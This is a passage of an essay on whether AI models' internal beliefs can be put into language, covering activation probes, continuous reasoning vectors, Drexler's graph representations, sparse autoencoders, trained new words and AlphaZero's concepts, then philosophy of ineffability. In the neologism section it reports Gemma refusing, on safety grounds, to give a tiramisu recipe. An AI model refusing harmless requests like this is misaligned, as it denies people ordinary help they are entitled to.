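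The researchers also recorded the model's activations, each a list of 4,096 numbers, as it read the stories without the questions. Linear probes predicted the ratings from these activations with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model had computed something close to the ratings without being asked for them.

Bigelow and colleagues propose that the model's beliefs move through a "conceptual belief space" with few dimensions. When they compressed the six ratings and the activations to low-dimensional maps, related emotions lay close together on both, and the distances between emotions on the two maps correlated at 0.92. The map of ratings also resembled one psychologists had made from people's judgements of how pleasant and intense emotions are. Changing an activation to make a story seem sadder also made it seem angrier and less happy, and the distances on the map partly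 predicted these side effects. An engineer who edits one belief in such a space should expect nearby beliefs to change too, whereas editing one line of a text file leaves the other lines as they were.

Each score is an average over possible ratings, so it is not quite a credence. A model that is certain a story deserves 5 out of 10 for sadness gives it 0.5, and so does a model that thinks 0 and 10 are equally likely. Averaging discards that difference, much as the word "probably" does. The method also covers only concepts the researchers selected, and it scores each one for the story as a whole, so it cannot show which character is sad.

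### Can one vector hold several alternatives?

Models that reason before answering usually write out their steps, and must choose one token at a time. With a method called Coconut, the model feeds its last activation back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Supporters claim that each vector in this continuous chain of thought can hold several lines of reasoning at once. They call this superposition too, but they mean rival answers rather than unrelated features that share a space.

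Suppose the agent has a list of one-way roads and must work out which of two villages a lorry can reach from the depot. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can solve such puzzles with continuous thoughts, which are vectors. Each vector blends all the places the lorry could have reached so far, and each step extends the blend by one road along every route. The number of steps is at most the greatest distance between two places, counted in roads. For a fixed-depth transformer that writes its steps as text, the best known result requires a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of places. In their experiments, a two-layer model trained to use continuous thoughts beat a 12-layer model that reasoned in text, and the blends emerged even though the training data contained only the best routes. *Emergence of Superposition*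 (2025) offers a theoretical reason for this. In a simplified model, training keeps the strength of the local search bounded, so the network continues to explore several branches.

Newer tests show that this depends heavily on how the model is trained. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) removed the continuous thoughts from models solving similar puzzles. A two-layer model trained from scratch to use them fell from 94.5% to 13.8% accuracy, and its vectors gave weight to several possible next steps. GPT-2, which had learned from ordinary text before it learned to use continuous thoughts, scored 99.0% with or without them. Its final answer was already dominant at the first step, so it had found a shortcut. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) also found that Coconut did not need its continuous thoughts on these puzzles. On arithmetic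 word problems, however, it reports that such thoughts do encode reasoning steps, so a vector can evidently encode a step without encoding the alternatives to it.

Another method, Soft Thinking, needs no training. It averages the embeddings of all the candidate next words, weighted by their probabilities, and gives the model this blend as its next input. Backour (2026) tested whether models preserve such blends in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*. He blended words for things with obvious colours, such as blood, grass and sky, in the proportions 50%, 25% and 25%, then asked for the colour of the result. A model that preserved the blend would have given "red" a probability of 50%, but the average probability was 99.5%.

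Training makes models worse at preserving a blend of two words. Backour scored models from 1, for preserving the blend perfectly, to 0, for reducing it to whichever word has the larger share. A trained model with 27 billion parameters scored 0.13, while copies of the same network with random weights averaged 0.61. For a model with 0.8 billion parameters, the scores were 0.63 when trained and 0.82 with random weights.

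Even a network that carried a blend perfectly through its layers could lose it at the output. The last step turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so averaging two sets of scores multiplies the probabilities together instead of averaging them. For two options with no common bias, Backour derives the rule

u′ = tanh(Lu / 2)

where *u* runs from −1 (all one option) to 1 (all the other), and *L* measures how differently the two branches rank what comes next. If each branch gives its own continuation a probability of 99%, *L* is about 4.6, and a blend of 60 to 40 becomes 71 to 29, then 88 to 12, then 97 to 3. If each gives its own continuation only 70%, *L* is about 0.85, and the blend becomes 54 to 46, then 52 to 48, then 51 to 49, so the agent soon can't tell which option had been ahead. The changeover comes at *L* = 2, and Backour measured values mostly above 2 in pretrained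 models.

This is compatible with the results on belief states. The activations that Balcells and colleagues studied encoded the odds between hidden states because the model had computed those odds from evidence. Averaging the embeddings of "blood" and "grass" produces an input unlike any the model was trained on, and there is no reason to expect the model to store its own uncertainty that way.

### How much could a vector hold?

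An activation of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. A 500-token note, about a page long, can carry at most 500 × log₂(100,000), or about 8,300 bits, if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. By this count, the vector has room for nearly eight times as much information as the note.

Both figures are upper limits, and the information in use may be far below them. Most strings of 500 tokens are gibberish. Similarly, a network never computes most of the vectors that 65,536 bits could specify, and many of those it does compute differ in ways that have no effect on later layers. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2025) reports an experiment in which Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues gave the abstracts of scientific papers to 11 models. They found that often fewer than 10% of the dimensions accounted for at least 90% of the variation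 in the activations. The other dimensions may still carry information. Saglam and colleagues note that the large variations may encode that a text is about physics, and the small ones that it is about fluid dynamics.

Suppose that 410 of the numbers varied independently and that later layers could distinguish 16 levels (4 bits) of each. The vector would carry 1,640 bits, only a fifth of the ceiling for the note. These assumptions are made up, but they show how easily the comparison can reverse. Comparing one vector with 500 tokens is also slightly artificial, because a model that reads 500 tokens computes an activation for every one of them at every layer.

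Experiments that put text into vectors help show what the extra room is for. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, trained one small network to compress four tokens into a vector and another to turn the vector back into tokens. A vector of ten numbers was enough to recover over 99.9% of the tokens. They estimate that a token carries 15 to 18 bits, so four tokens carry 60 to 72 bits, while ten 16-bit numbers can hold 160.

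That vector was useless for the researchers' purpose, which was to build a language model that predicts vectors instead of tokens. Such a model's predictions are always slightly off, and a slight change to one of the ten numbers could turn the text into something unrelated. The researchers retrained the system with noise and used 128 numbers instead of ten. It then recovered over 99.9% of the tokens even when they disturbed every number substantially. The vector was now almost 13 times longer for the same length of text, and most of the added room served to tolerate errors. A model's activations presumably need some tolerance as well, since features in superposition constantly interfere with one another.

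### Negation, roles and exact combinations

If a decoder can recover every token from a vector, the vector also preserves each "not" and the word order. So the weaknesses of single vectors come more from how probes, search tools and later layers read them, mostly by direction and distance, than from what they can store.

An activation might have one direction for whether a pair of terms belongs together, as "Paris" and "capital of France" do, and another for whether the sentence negates the link with a "not". The sentence is true when exactly one of these holds. No linear probe can read truth from these two features. Its score would be *b*, plus *w*₁ if the pair belongs together, plus *w*₂ if there is a "not", and it would have to be positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. The two kinds of true sentence score *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b*, so their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, must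 be positive. The two kinds of false sentence score *b* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b*, which have the same sum, so it would also have to be negative, which is impossible.

A probe can therefore handle negation only if the model has already computed whether the whole sentence is true and represents the result along a separate direction. The truth probes that Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined may have failed on negated sentences because they had learned only to detect matching pairs.

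Roles cause a similar problem. Adding up the word embeddings gives the same vector for "The council sued the contractor" and "The contractor sued the council". To tell these apart, a model can use separate directions for the council as plaintiff and the council as defendant, and likewise for every other party and role. Or it can spread the information over several vectors, as with the matching tags that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found.

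Exact combinations take many numbers to store for a different reason. Suppose the council will close either the Arnfield bridge or the mill bridge, but not both. Storing a credence of 0.5 for each closure takes only two numbers but loses the link between them. An agent that treated the closures as independent would give a probability of 0.25 to both bridges being shut, but the correct figure is 0. Keeping the link requires a credence for each combination of open and shut bridges, and the number of combinations doubles with every bridge added. In English, one short sentence can state the link: "The council will close exactly one of the two bridges."

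Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found that transformers tend to save dimensions by tracking hidden processes separately. They trained models on five hidden processes with three dimensions each. Tracking every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes only 10. When the processes were independent given the tokens, the models used about 10 dimensions without making their predictions worse. When the processes were linked, the models still tracked them separately at first, which made their predictions less accurate, and added dimensions only gradually during training. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) found a similar separation in transformers trained on exchanges between two agents, where each agent's beliefs could be read separately.

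The number of dimensions also limits how well an agent can search its notes by comparing embeddings. Suppose the embeddings had only two entries and equal lengths, so that the notes lay on a circle. Each request would also be a point on the circle, and the two notes closest to it would always be neighbours. Ten notes form 45 possible pairs, but only 10 of those pairs could be the two closest to a request, however well the system was trained. If a request needed two notes from opposite sides of the circle, the search would always return at least one wrong note.

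Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which raises the limit without removing it. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), Weller and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of dimensions, once there are enough documents, no query can return certain combinations of them as its top results. They also built a test from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, with questions such as "Who likes apples?" that each had two correct answers. Leading embedding models of the time placed fewer than 20% of the correct descriptions among their first 100 results, while an ordinary keyword search did far better.

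## Can separate vectors for concepts and entities combine the strengths of both?

An English sentence can state exactly which of two bridges will close, and a vector can encode fine differences that no common word marks. A system might do both if it kept items separate and recorded the relations between them, as a sentence does, but represented each item with an embedding instead of a word. *Language for Intelligent Machines* (Drexler, 2021) proposed such structures, called quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs). Drexler wanted AI systems to write things worth adding to shared knowledge, and he thought human language was a poor medium for this.

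### From sentences to graphs of vectors

A QNR is a graph, which is a set of nodes connected by links. Each node carries an embedding and serves as a word. The links serve as syntax, showing, for example, what will close and when, and they can carry labels or embeddings of their own. Training determines both the vectors and how the system links them.

Agents would keep these graphs in a large shared store outside the network. Drexler argues for this in a 2022 post, *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*. Language models had memorised the first 824 digits of pi, and he finds it implausible that training a network with a trillion weights is the best way to store the 824th. An agent would instead search the store for graphs whose embeddings are similar to its current question, and could write new graphs back. Drexler adds that similarity search is poorly suited to holding the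 parts of one graph together. Without the graph's explicit links, an agent that stored "Arnfield bridge", "closure" and "March" separately and relied on similarity to reunite them might retrieve the closure of some other bridge.

The delivery agent's January belief could be a graph with nodes for the Arnfield bridge, a closure and the coming March. One link marks the bridge as the thing that closes, and another marks March as the time. The closure node has a credence of 0.8 and a link to the council's notice as the source. Another node represents the 40 extra minutes to Upper Arnfield, with a link labelled "because of" to the closure.

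When the second notice arrives in February, a program can lower the credence to 0.09 and add a link to the new notice without changing the nodes for the bridge or March. It can also use the "because of" link, which the plain text file lacked, to find the 40 minutes and remove them.

A graph with ordinary words at its nodes would allow the same edits. The embeddings add detail to each node. For example, the vector for this closure could lie between those for a full closure and a single-lane restriction, and the bridge's vector could encode its width and usual traffic. These details are as hard to edit as those in any other vector, so an engineer can correct the connections between nodes much more easily than their contents.

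Sharing the store is also difficult because every system must interpret the vectors in the same way. *QNR Prospects* (2022), a blog review of Drexler's longer report, notes that the approach seems to require a standard space of meanings, and that adding concepts to this space one at a time may give worse embeddings. The reviewer is still hopeful that people could inspect such a store. He expects the difficulty of finding a belief in a network's weights to grow roughly in proportion to how much the weights store. In a QNR store, he guesses that the difficulty of understanding one concept grows at worst with the logarithm of the number of concepts. If so, going from a thousand concepts to a million would only double the difficulty, but nobody has measured this.

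### Is this form strictly more expressive than language?

Drexler argues that an embedding can stand for any word, and also for things that have no word, and that a directed graph can represent the syntax of any sentence, as well as other structures. He concludes that QNRs can express everything a natural language can, and more.

Drexler's best example is faces. A network can represent each face as a point in a space with roughly 100 dimensions, and moving through the space changes the face gradually. Two nearby faces may look clearly different to us, yet we would struggle to describe the difference. He expects differences to be similarly hard to describe in subjects that we cannot picture.

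The example supports a weaker claim than the one about strict expressiveness, namely that a text can identify the face without being a description people can use. If each of the 100 dimensions has 8 distinguishable levels, the vector carries 300 bits, enough to pick out one of about 10⁹⁰ faces. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry 16.6 bits, so a code of 19 tokens could identify any of these faces. But the code would look like gibberish, and a person could not picture the face from it. A normal description of the same length, such as "a thin man of about fifty with heavy eyebrows and a slightly crooked nose", fits a great many faces.

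The same is true of whole graphs. A computer stores any QNR as a finite string of digits, which someone could write out as text. Drexler suggests saving space by using integers to designate embeddings from a fixed vocabulary, which would make each embedding rather like a word in a very large dictionary. His claim holds for single words and ordinary syntax, but it is doubtful for a language that includes numerals and agreed codes.

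Drexler also makes a separate, stronger claim that QNRs could greatly outperform natural language in practice, but he leaves the argument for it to his 175-page report, *QNRs*. One advantage he gives there is that training can move a vector slightly towards a better value, which it can't do with a word because English has no series of words running gradually from "close" to "restrict".

### Objections to the proposal, and Drexler's reply

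A commenter on the 2022 post asked for a brief mathematical definition of a QNR. He couldn't see how Drexler had defined a syntax over embeddings that would generalise both formal logic and natural language. The post does define QNRs as graphs with vectors attached and a language-like meaning. The first half of this is easy to write down:

G = (N, L, f, g), with L ⊆ N × N, f: N → ℝᵈ and g: L → ℝᵏ

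Here N is the set of nodes and L is the set of links, while f gives each node its vector and g does the same for each link. This definition fits almost any network with vectors attached, including the map of interacting yeast proteins that Drexler uses as an illustration. It doesn't determine which graphs are well formed, or how the meaning of a graph depends on its parts. For example, a QNR could express "not" with a node, with a label on a link or with a direction inside a vector. Drexler leaves such choices to training, so engineers would have to study a trained system to find out what its graphs meant.

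The same commenter also doubted that the graphs would make a system much easier to understand. Without constraints, a network probably represents the world in complicated ways that people can't follow. If engineers make it store its knowledge in simple, readable graphs and it still performs as well, the complicated representations have presumably moved to a part of the system they did not constrain. For instance, the delivery agent's graph might give the closure a credence of 0.8, while the network that reads the graph has learned that this council's works always start late and keeps sending lorries over the bridge. The commenter expected this problem to grow as learning algorithms became more powerful. He still thought QNRs were a useful way to understand an AI system's knowledge in broad terms.

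Drexler replied that the objection was based on a misguided picture of AI as a single agent with one search algorithm. He expected separate systems to learn separate tasks, noting that learning to drive does not give a system deep knowledge of quantum physics. Engineers could give each agent enough capacity for its own task, but not vastly more, and let it pass difficult problems to other services. The shared store would complement opaque networks, which would still handle skills such as fluent conversation.

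The reply works well for small, specialised agents, which have little spare capacity for hidden knowledge. It is much weaker for an agent like the one at the haulage firm, because the general-purpose language model that reads its notes already encodes a lot of information about quantum physics.

### Entity embeddings and sparse autoencoders

Drexler says that no sharp line separates QNRs from existing combinations of vectors and graphs. Researchers had already given embeddings to the people, places and other entities in databases of facts. RotatE, a 2019 system that his post cites, represents each entity as a list of complex numbers, and each relation as a list of rotations, one for each number. If *h* and *t* are the vectors for two entities and *r* is the relation, the system learns values such that

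t ≈ h ∘ r

for true facts, where ∘ multiplies the lists entry by entry. To guess a missing fact, it rotates the first entity's vector and looks for the entity nearest to the result. A relation that holds in both directions, such as "is married to", can use half turns, because two half turns lead back to the starting point.

Researchers soon added similar memories to language models. In 2020, Févry and colleagues at Google built *Entities as Experts*, a model that fetched a separate embedding when the text mentioned a known entity. *Facts as Experts*, by Verga and colleagues, added a memory of facts linking such entities, which engineers could edit without retraining the model. These systems came close to the graph for the bridge but relied on lists of entities and relations that people had already compiled.

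A sparse autoencoder looks for discrete items in a network that nobody designed to have them. It approximates an activation *h* as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a direction in a learned dictionary and each *f* is a strength, which is zero or positive. In a common version, training reduces the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty makes most strengths zero, so each activation uses only a few of perhaps tens of thousands of entries. For the delivery agent, an activation might break down into 2.1 of an entry for bridges, 1.4 of one for road closures and 0.6 of one for spring months. (These numbers are made up.)

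The entries act somewhat like words, since the same ones recur in many combinations. But the result is closer to a list of keywords than to a sentence, because nothing in it links the closure to the bridge. The entries have no names, so a person or another language model has to label each one by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. The label "road closures" would be misleading if the entry responded only to official notices.

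Some concepts get no dictionary entry. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million entries on a model that could list all the London boroughs, but they found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs. An agent could likewise hold a belief about Arnfield that has no entry for an inspector to find.

### Adding new words to human language

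People usually label machine concepts with existing words, which encourages them to assume that a model's concept matches their own. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for new words instead. Researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked positive and negative feeling in text, and named it the "sentiment neuron". The paper argues that a new word for it would remind people that the neuron probably differs from human ideas of sentiment. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that a long description may exist for any concept, but compare relying on one to describing a house every time instead of saying "house".

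They also propose a way to make such words. Engineers add a new token to a model's vocabulary and use it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They then train only that token's embedding, using pairs of answers in which one shows the concept and the other doesn't. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. The result is a small version of the middle course, an English sentence in which one word is a specially trained vector.

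In one of their tests, a version of Gemma, a small open model from Google, never met requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. It met them much more often when a new word replaced "ensure" in the request. Another new word stood for variety. To test it, the researchers asked the model to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within 10 tries 69% of the time, but ordinary Gemma kept choosing 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of finding it within 100 tries. The new word greatly increased that chance.

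The third test used a new word to convey a concept from the model to humans. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma wrote effusive ones and scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average. Adding "not" lowered the average to 3.2 and led the model to refuse, on safety grounds, to give a recipe for tiramisu. The word therefore gave the researchers some information about which answers Gemma scores poorly, although the difference in scores was modest.

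In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma-3-4B. For each of seven simple concepts, they trained a new word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions. They then asked Gemma twelve questions about what each word meant, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined the answers into one long description. To check the description, they put it in the request in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. They did the same with single-word synonyms.

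In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples. For short answers, 0% is 787 words and 100% is 90 words, so 105% is an average of about 55 words.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
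| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The model had never seen a description of any of these words, so it is surprising that its own descriptions worked nearly as well as the words did. But the test measures how strongly a description affects behaviour, and a description of a different concept can have the same effect. The long description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, which produces wrong answers but not necessarily the kind in the training examples.

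Some of the synonyms also seem to come from the embedding's initial value rather than from training. The researchers initialized the embedding for frequent use of "like" as a copy of the embedding for "single", and the model later gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as its synonyms. None of these had much effect.

The oddest synonym was "lack", which Gemma gave in an informal early trial for a new word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had never been trained on the new word, but the same request cut its median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works for models but not for people. Both models come from Google, so related training could explain why they share it. The example also shows that a model's definition can be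 accurate and in plain English, yet still be misunderstood by a reader.

New words are most useful for concepts that English has no word for. In a later experiment, "likely" described answers that Gemini rated as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time when shown five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time when given a trained word. The researchers trained this word together with words for short answers and for answers containing more numbers, so that users could combine them. When they asked for all three at once, the words scored 0.48 out of 1 and the examples 0.39. But for short answers alone, the examples succeeded 92% of the time and the trained word 74%.

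The haulage firm probably doesn't need a new word for "bridge". The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that advanced systems will probably keep roughly our concepts of perceptible things, such as dogs and tables, and develop alien ones in physics, mathematics and specialised activities such as games.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good test because AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that its network still encoded many human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not have.

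They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had considered. For each comparison, they looked for a vector with few non-zero entries that gave the activations a higher score at each step of the chosen line than at the matching step of the worse ones. Such a vector might correspond to the idea behind the chosen line, but it might also be useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters.

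The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught to another program. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then checked whether patterns in AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each remaining vector better than patterns in human games could, and removed the 27.1% that failed.

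Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
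| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster placed his bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square and later gave up its queen for a long-term advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, but acknowledge that this description may not fully capture it. A player could hardly find the queen sacrifice from that description. The grandmaster who studied the concept improved from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4 by looking at examples.

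The study is too small to show how much of the players' improvement came from learning the concepts. It had no comparison group, the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may merely have encouraged the players to look for more unusual moves. Schut and colleagues think players this experienced were less likely than most to be influenced in that last way, but they call the result a proof of concept.

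## Can every belief be put into language in principle?

The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples, and the researchers' own description of one concept may not have fully captured it. Perhaps no sentence could state that concept. Or a sentence might state it but need words that nobody has coined, run to thousands of pages, or not be enough for a player to find the move. People who disagree about whether language can express every belief often have different problems in mind, so it helps to separate five senses of "expressible".

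| Sense | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Truth conditions | Some sentence, in some possible language and at any length, is true in exactly the circumstances in which the belief is true |
| Current vocabulary | Such a sentence exists in words that people already have |
| Readable length | Such a sentence is short enough for a person to read |
| Use | Someone who accepts the sentence can infer and do what the believer can |
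| Credence | The sentence also conveys how confident the believer is |

A fact can be expressible in some of these senses and not in others. *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (Hofweber, 2016) gives the example of the distance between every two grains of sand on Earth. There are about 10²⁴ grains, so there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs. We can state each distance in existing words, and joining all these statements with "and" would give a sentence with the right truth conditions, but nobody would live long enough to read it. Hofweber calls such a fact de facto ineffable. A completely ineffable fact would be one that people could not think or state even with unlimited time and memory.

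### From propositions to sentences

The simplest argument that language can express every belief starts from the premise that every belief is a belief in a proposition. We state propositions with that-clauses, such as "that the Arnfield bridge will close in March". Removing "that" leaves a sentence with the same truth conditions as the belief, so every belief has a matching sentence.

This works for any belief we can already report, but it assumes that every proposition has a that-clause, which is the point in dispute. Whether every proposition does depends on how that-clauses work. On the view Hofweber calls externalism, propositions exist independently of language and that-clauses pick them out much as names pick out people, so a proposition could exist without a that-clause for it.

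On the opposite view, internalism, that-clauses don't refer to anything, and talk of "every proposition" generalises over the sentences of our own language. "We can express every proposition" then amounts to an endless list of claims, such as "we can express that the bridge will close" and "we can express that the valley road is clear". Each claim is true, because we express the proposition when we write the claim down.

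Hofweber acknowledges that this looks like a trick. He contrasts it with someone who claims to own everything, then explains that "everything" covers only their own things. That person leaves out things that exist, whereas according to internalism there are no further propositions to leave out.

Internalism implies that no creature could represent a fact that we cannot. This is hard to accept, because a honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece, and we can easily imagine creatures that represent facts we can't, just as we represent facts the bee can't. Hofweber thinks there is good but inconclusive reason to accept internalism anyway. Anyone who rejects it should expect that human language cannot express some facts, even in the sense of truth conditions. Humans could not think those facts either, so only some other kind of mind could believe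 them.

### Searle's principle and Katz's

In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle proposed the principle of expressibility, that "whatever can be meant can be said". He considered it true because of what language is. Wilson notes in a review of *Speech Acts* that Searle admitted an existing language may be inadequate, but held that its speakers can in principle add new terms or other devices. The principle is therefore about truth conditions, and does not mean there is a sentence in current vocabulary. Searle also said that others might not understand the sentence, and that it might not have every effect the speaker wanted, so the principle does not support expressibility in the sense of use.

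Wilson objects that the principle is false if meaning exists separately from language, as a pain exists separately from any cry. Pain is a poor example, because a pain is neither true nor false. Similarly, Hofweber says that people who have no words for how glad they are can still state the degree, by saying that they are very, very happy, but can't make the listener feel it. Still, the objection shows that the principle needs an argument. The principle is trivial if people can mean only what some sentence could say. Otherwise, it can't be established just by calling it a truth about language.

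The principle also covers only what people mean when they speak or write, and people never express many of their beliefs. A claim about all beliefs would need a stronger version, that whatever can be thought can be said. Fraissler examines this version in a dissertation on the subject.

Jerrold Katz, a philosopher of language, went further with his principle of effability, which holds that any natural language can express any proposition. He attributed people's failures to find words to their command of the language, not to the language itself. The essay *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* defends the principle, granting that nobody can prove it but adding that a single counterexample would refute it and that all attempts to find one have failed. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody could state in English a proposition that English cannot express, so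 a counterexample of that kind could exist without anyone being able to produce it.

Comparing two languages is a fairer test. Hofweber (2005), in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, considers the property of tasting better than Diet Pepsi. Ancient Greek had no phrase that expressed this property on every occasion, and its speakers never encountered the drink. But a speaker who had been given some could have used the Greek for "tasting better than this" to express it. So effability is false if we rule out pointing, but it may be true if we allow speakers to be in any situation. Hofweber conjectures that all human languages can express the same things under the second condition, and he says that evidence about actual languages could refute this.

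The example also counts against the view that current vocabulary can express every belief. English has fixed phrases for properties that Ancient Greek could express only by pointing, and future languages will probably have phrases for properties that English has no phrase for now. Sm
ells are one current gap. Trott reports in *Language models and the ineffable* that English speakers agree much less on names for smells than on names for things they see, whereas the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name smells as consistently as sights. The English difficulty with smells therefore seems to come from a shortage of words rather than a limit on language.

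Nobody can point at a quark, so the word "quark" is a harder case. Hofweber suggests that physicists could have given it a meaning by stating a theory and defining quarks as whatever the theory truly describes, or by defining them as whatever causes certain readings on an instrument. The first approach leaves us to explain how the theory's own terms got their meanings, and the second relies on pointing again, this time at the instrument.

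### Coining a word for a thought

If a belief has no word, we could try to coin one. Suppose Alice is now thinking about only one fact. Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, observes that we can stipulate that the sentence "Xyzzies" states that fact. We can therefore express any fact that an identifiable person can think about on its own at an identifiable time.

This is a good argument about truth conditions. If Alice's thought is that the bridge will close in March, "Xyzzies" is true if the bridge closes then and false otherwise. But someone who hears "Xyzzies" and trusts Alice learns only that something she thought is true, so they can't tell whether to send the lorry by the valley road. Hofweber similarly remarks that if we borrowed a predicate from an alien, saying that something "is wallereanesfsa" might be enough to represent the property, even if we had no idea what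 we were representing.

Pruss himself thinks the method could fail for some facts. If a person can think about a fact F only while also thinking about two others, G and H, and we cannot distinguish F from them, then we could not stipulate that a word means F alone. In his main example, only God can think F. Like any fact, F presumably has infinitely many logical consequences, and God, who thinks every fact, would always think them too. We might be unable to distinguish F from some of them.

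If G and H follow logically from F, and we can pick out the group of three, the example doesn't show that F's truth conditions are inexpressible. "F and G and H" is true in exactly the circumstances in which F is true, so a word for the whole group would have F's truth conditions. The argument still works if we can't pick out even the group. It also works if G and H are independent of F, because a word for the group would then be false in some circumstances where F is true.

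Pruss doubts that human thoughts are ever inseparable in this way. We can usually specify a thought with a phrase such as "the main fact she was thinking about at noon", so he concludes that humans cannot think anything they cannot express. He adds that a mathematician can define the new word "continuous" using the old word "limit", but introducing some other new words requires pointing at something outside language. Adding these words to a written document would not help a reader who had never encountered what they stand for.

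### Writing the numbers out

Text can exactly preserve any belief that a machine stores as a vector, because the vector can be written out as digits, as one of Drexler's graphs could be. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each would take about 20,000 decimal digits, or seven or eight pages.

Any belief stored as a vector can be written out as a list of numbers, but this proves very little about whether the belief can be put into language, because the list is not a sentence. The list "0.12, −1.87, 0.40, …" is neither true nor false. It encodes a belief about a bridge, for example, only in a particular network at a particular layer, and the same numbers in another network might encode something unrelated or nothing at all. An engineer could also reorder the entries in a network's activations and rearrange the weights to match. The network would produce exactly the same text and have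 the same beliefs, but the list of numbers for each belief would be different.

In *General Semantics*, the philosopher David Lewis criticised some linguists for a similar mistake. They had explained what English sentences mean by translating them into an artificial notation, which he called Markerese. Lewis objected that we can know a sentence's Markerese translation without knowing under what conditions the sentence would be true. Similarly, a reader could copy out all 20,000 digits without knowing whether they concern a bridge.

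We could turn the digits into a sentence by writing, "At layer 20, this network's activation is (0.12, −1.87, 0.40, …)." But this sentence has the wrong truth conditions, because it is about the network and would be true even if the bridge stayed open.

A better attempt is, "What this network takes to be true when its activation is (0.12, −1.87, 0.40, …) is in fact true." If the activation has a definite content, this sentence is true when the belief is. But it works like "Xyzzies", or like "Everything Jones said during the trial is true", which Hofweber points out we can say even when we've forgotten what Jones said. To find out what the belief was, a reader would still need the network and a way to interpret it. The digits therefore label the belief, but add nothing to the argument from coining words.

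### Are there more propositions than sentences?

The best-known mathematical argument that some beliefs can't be put into language compares the sizes of two infinite collections. English has finitely many words and each sentence is finitely long, so we can number all the sentences by listing the shortest first and sorting those of equal length alphabetically. Mathematicians call a collection that can be numbered this way countable.

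The real numbers, which include all infinite decimals, are not countable. Given any list of real numbers between 0 and 1, we can construct a number that differs from the first in its first decimal place, from the second in its second, and so on (avoiding 0s and 9s, because 0.4999… equals 0.5). This number is not on the list, so no such list is complete. For every real number *r*, there is the fact that *r* is a real number, so there are more facts than sentences.

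Hofweber replies that one sentence can state different facts on different occasions. "This is a real number" states a different fact for each number that "this" refers to. If we write *x* for "this", we can put his reply as

∀r ∃x ⋁ₚ (that p[x] is the fact that r is a real number)

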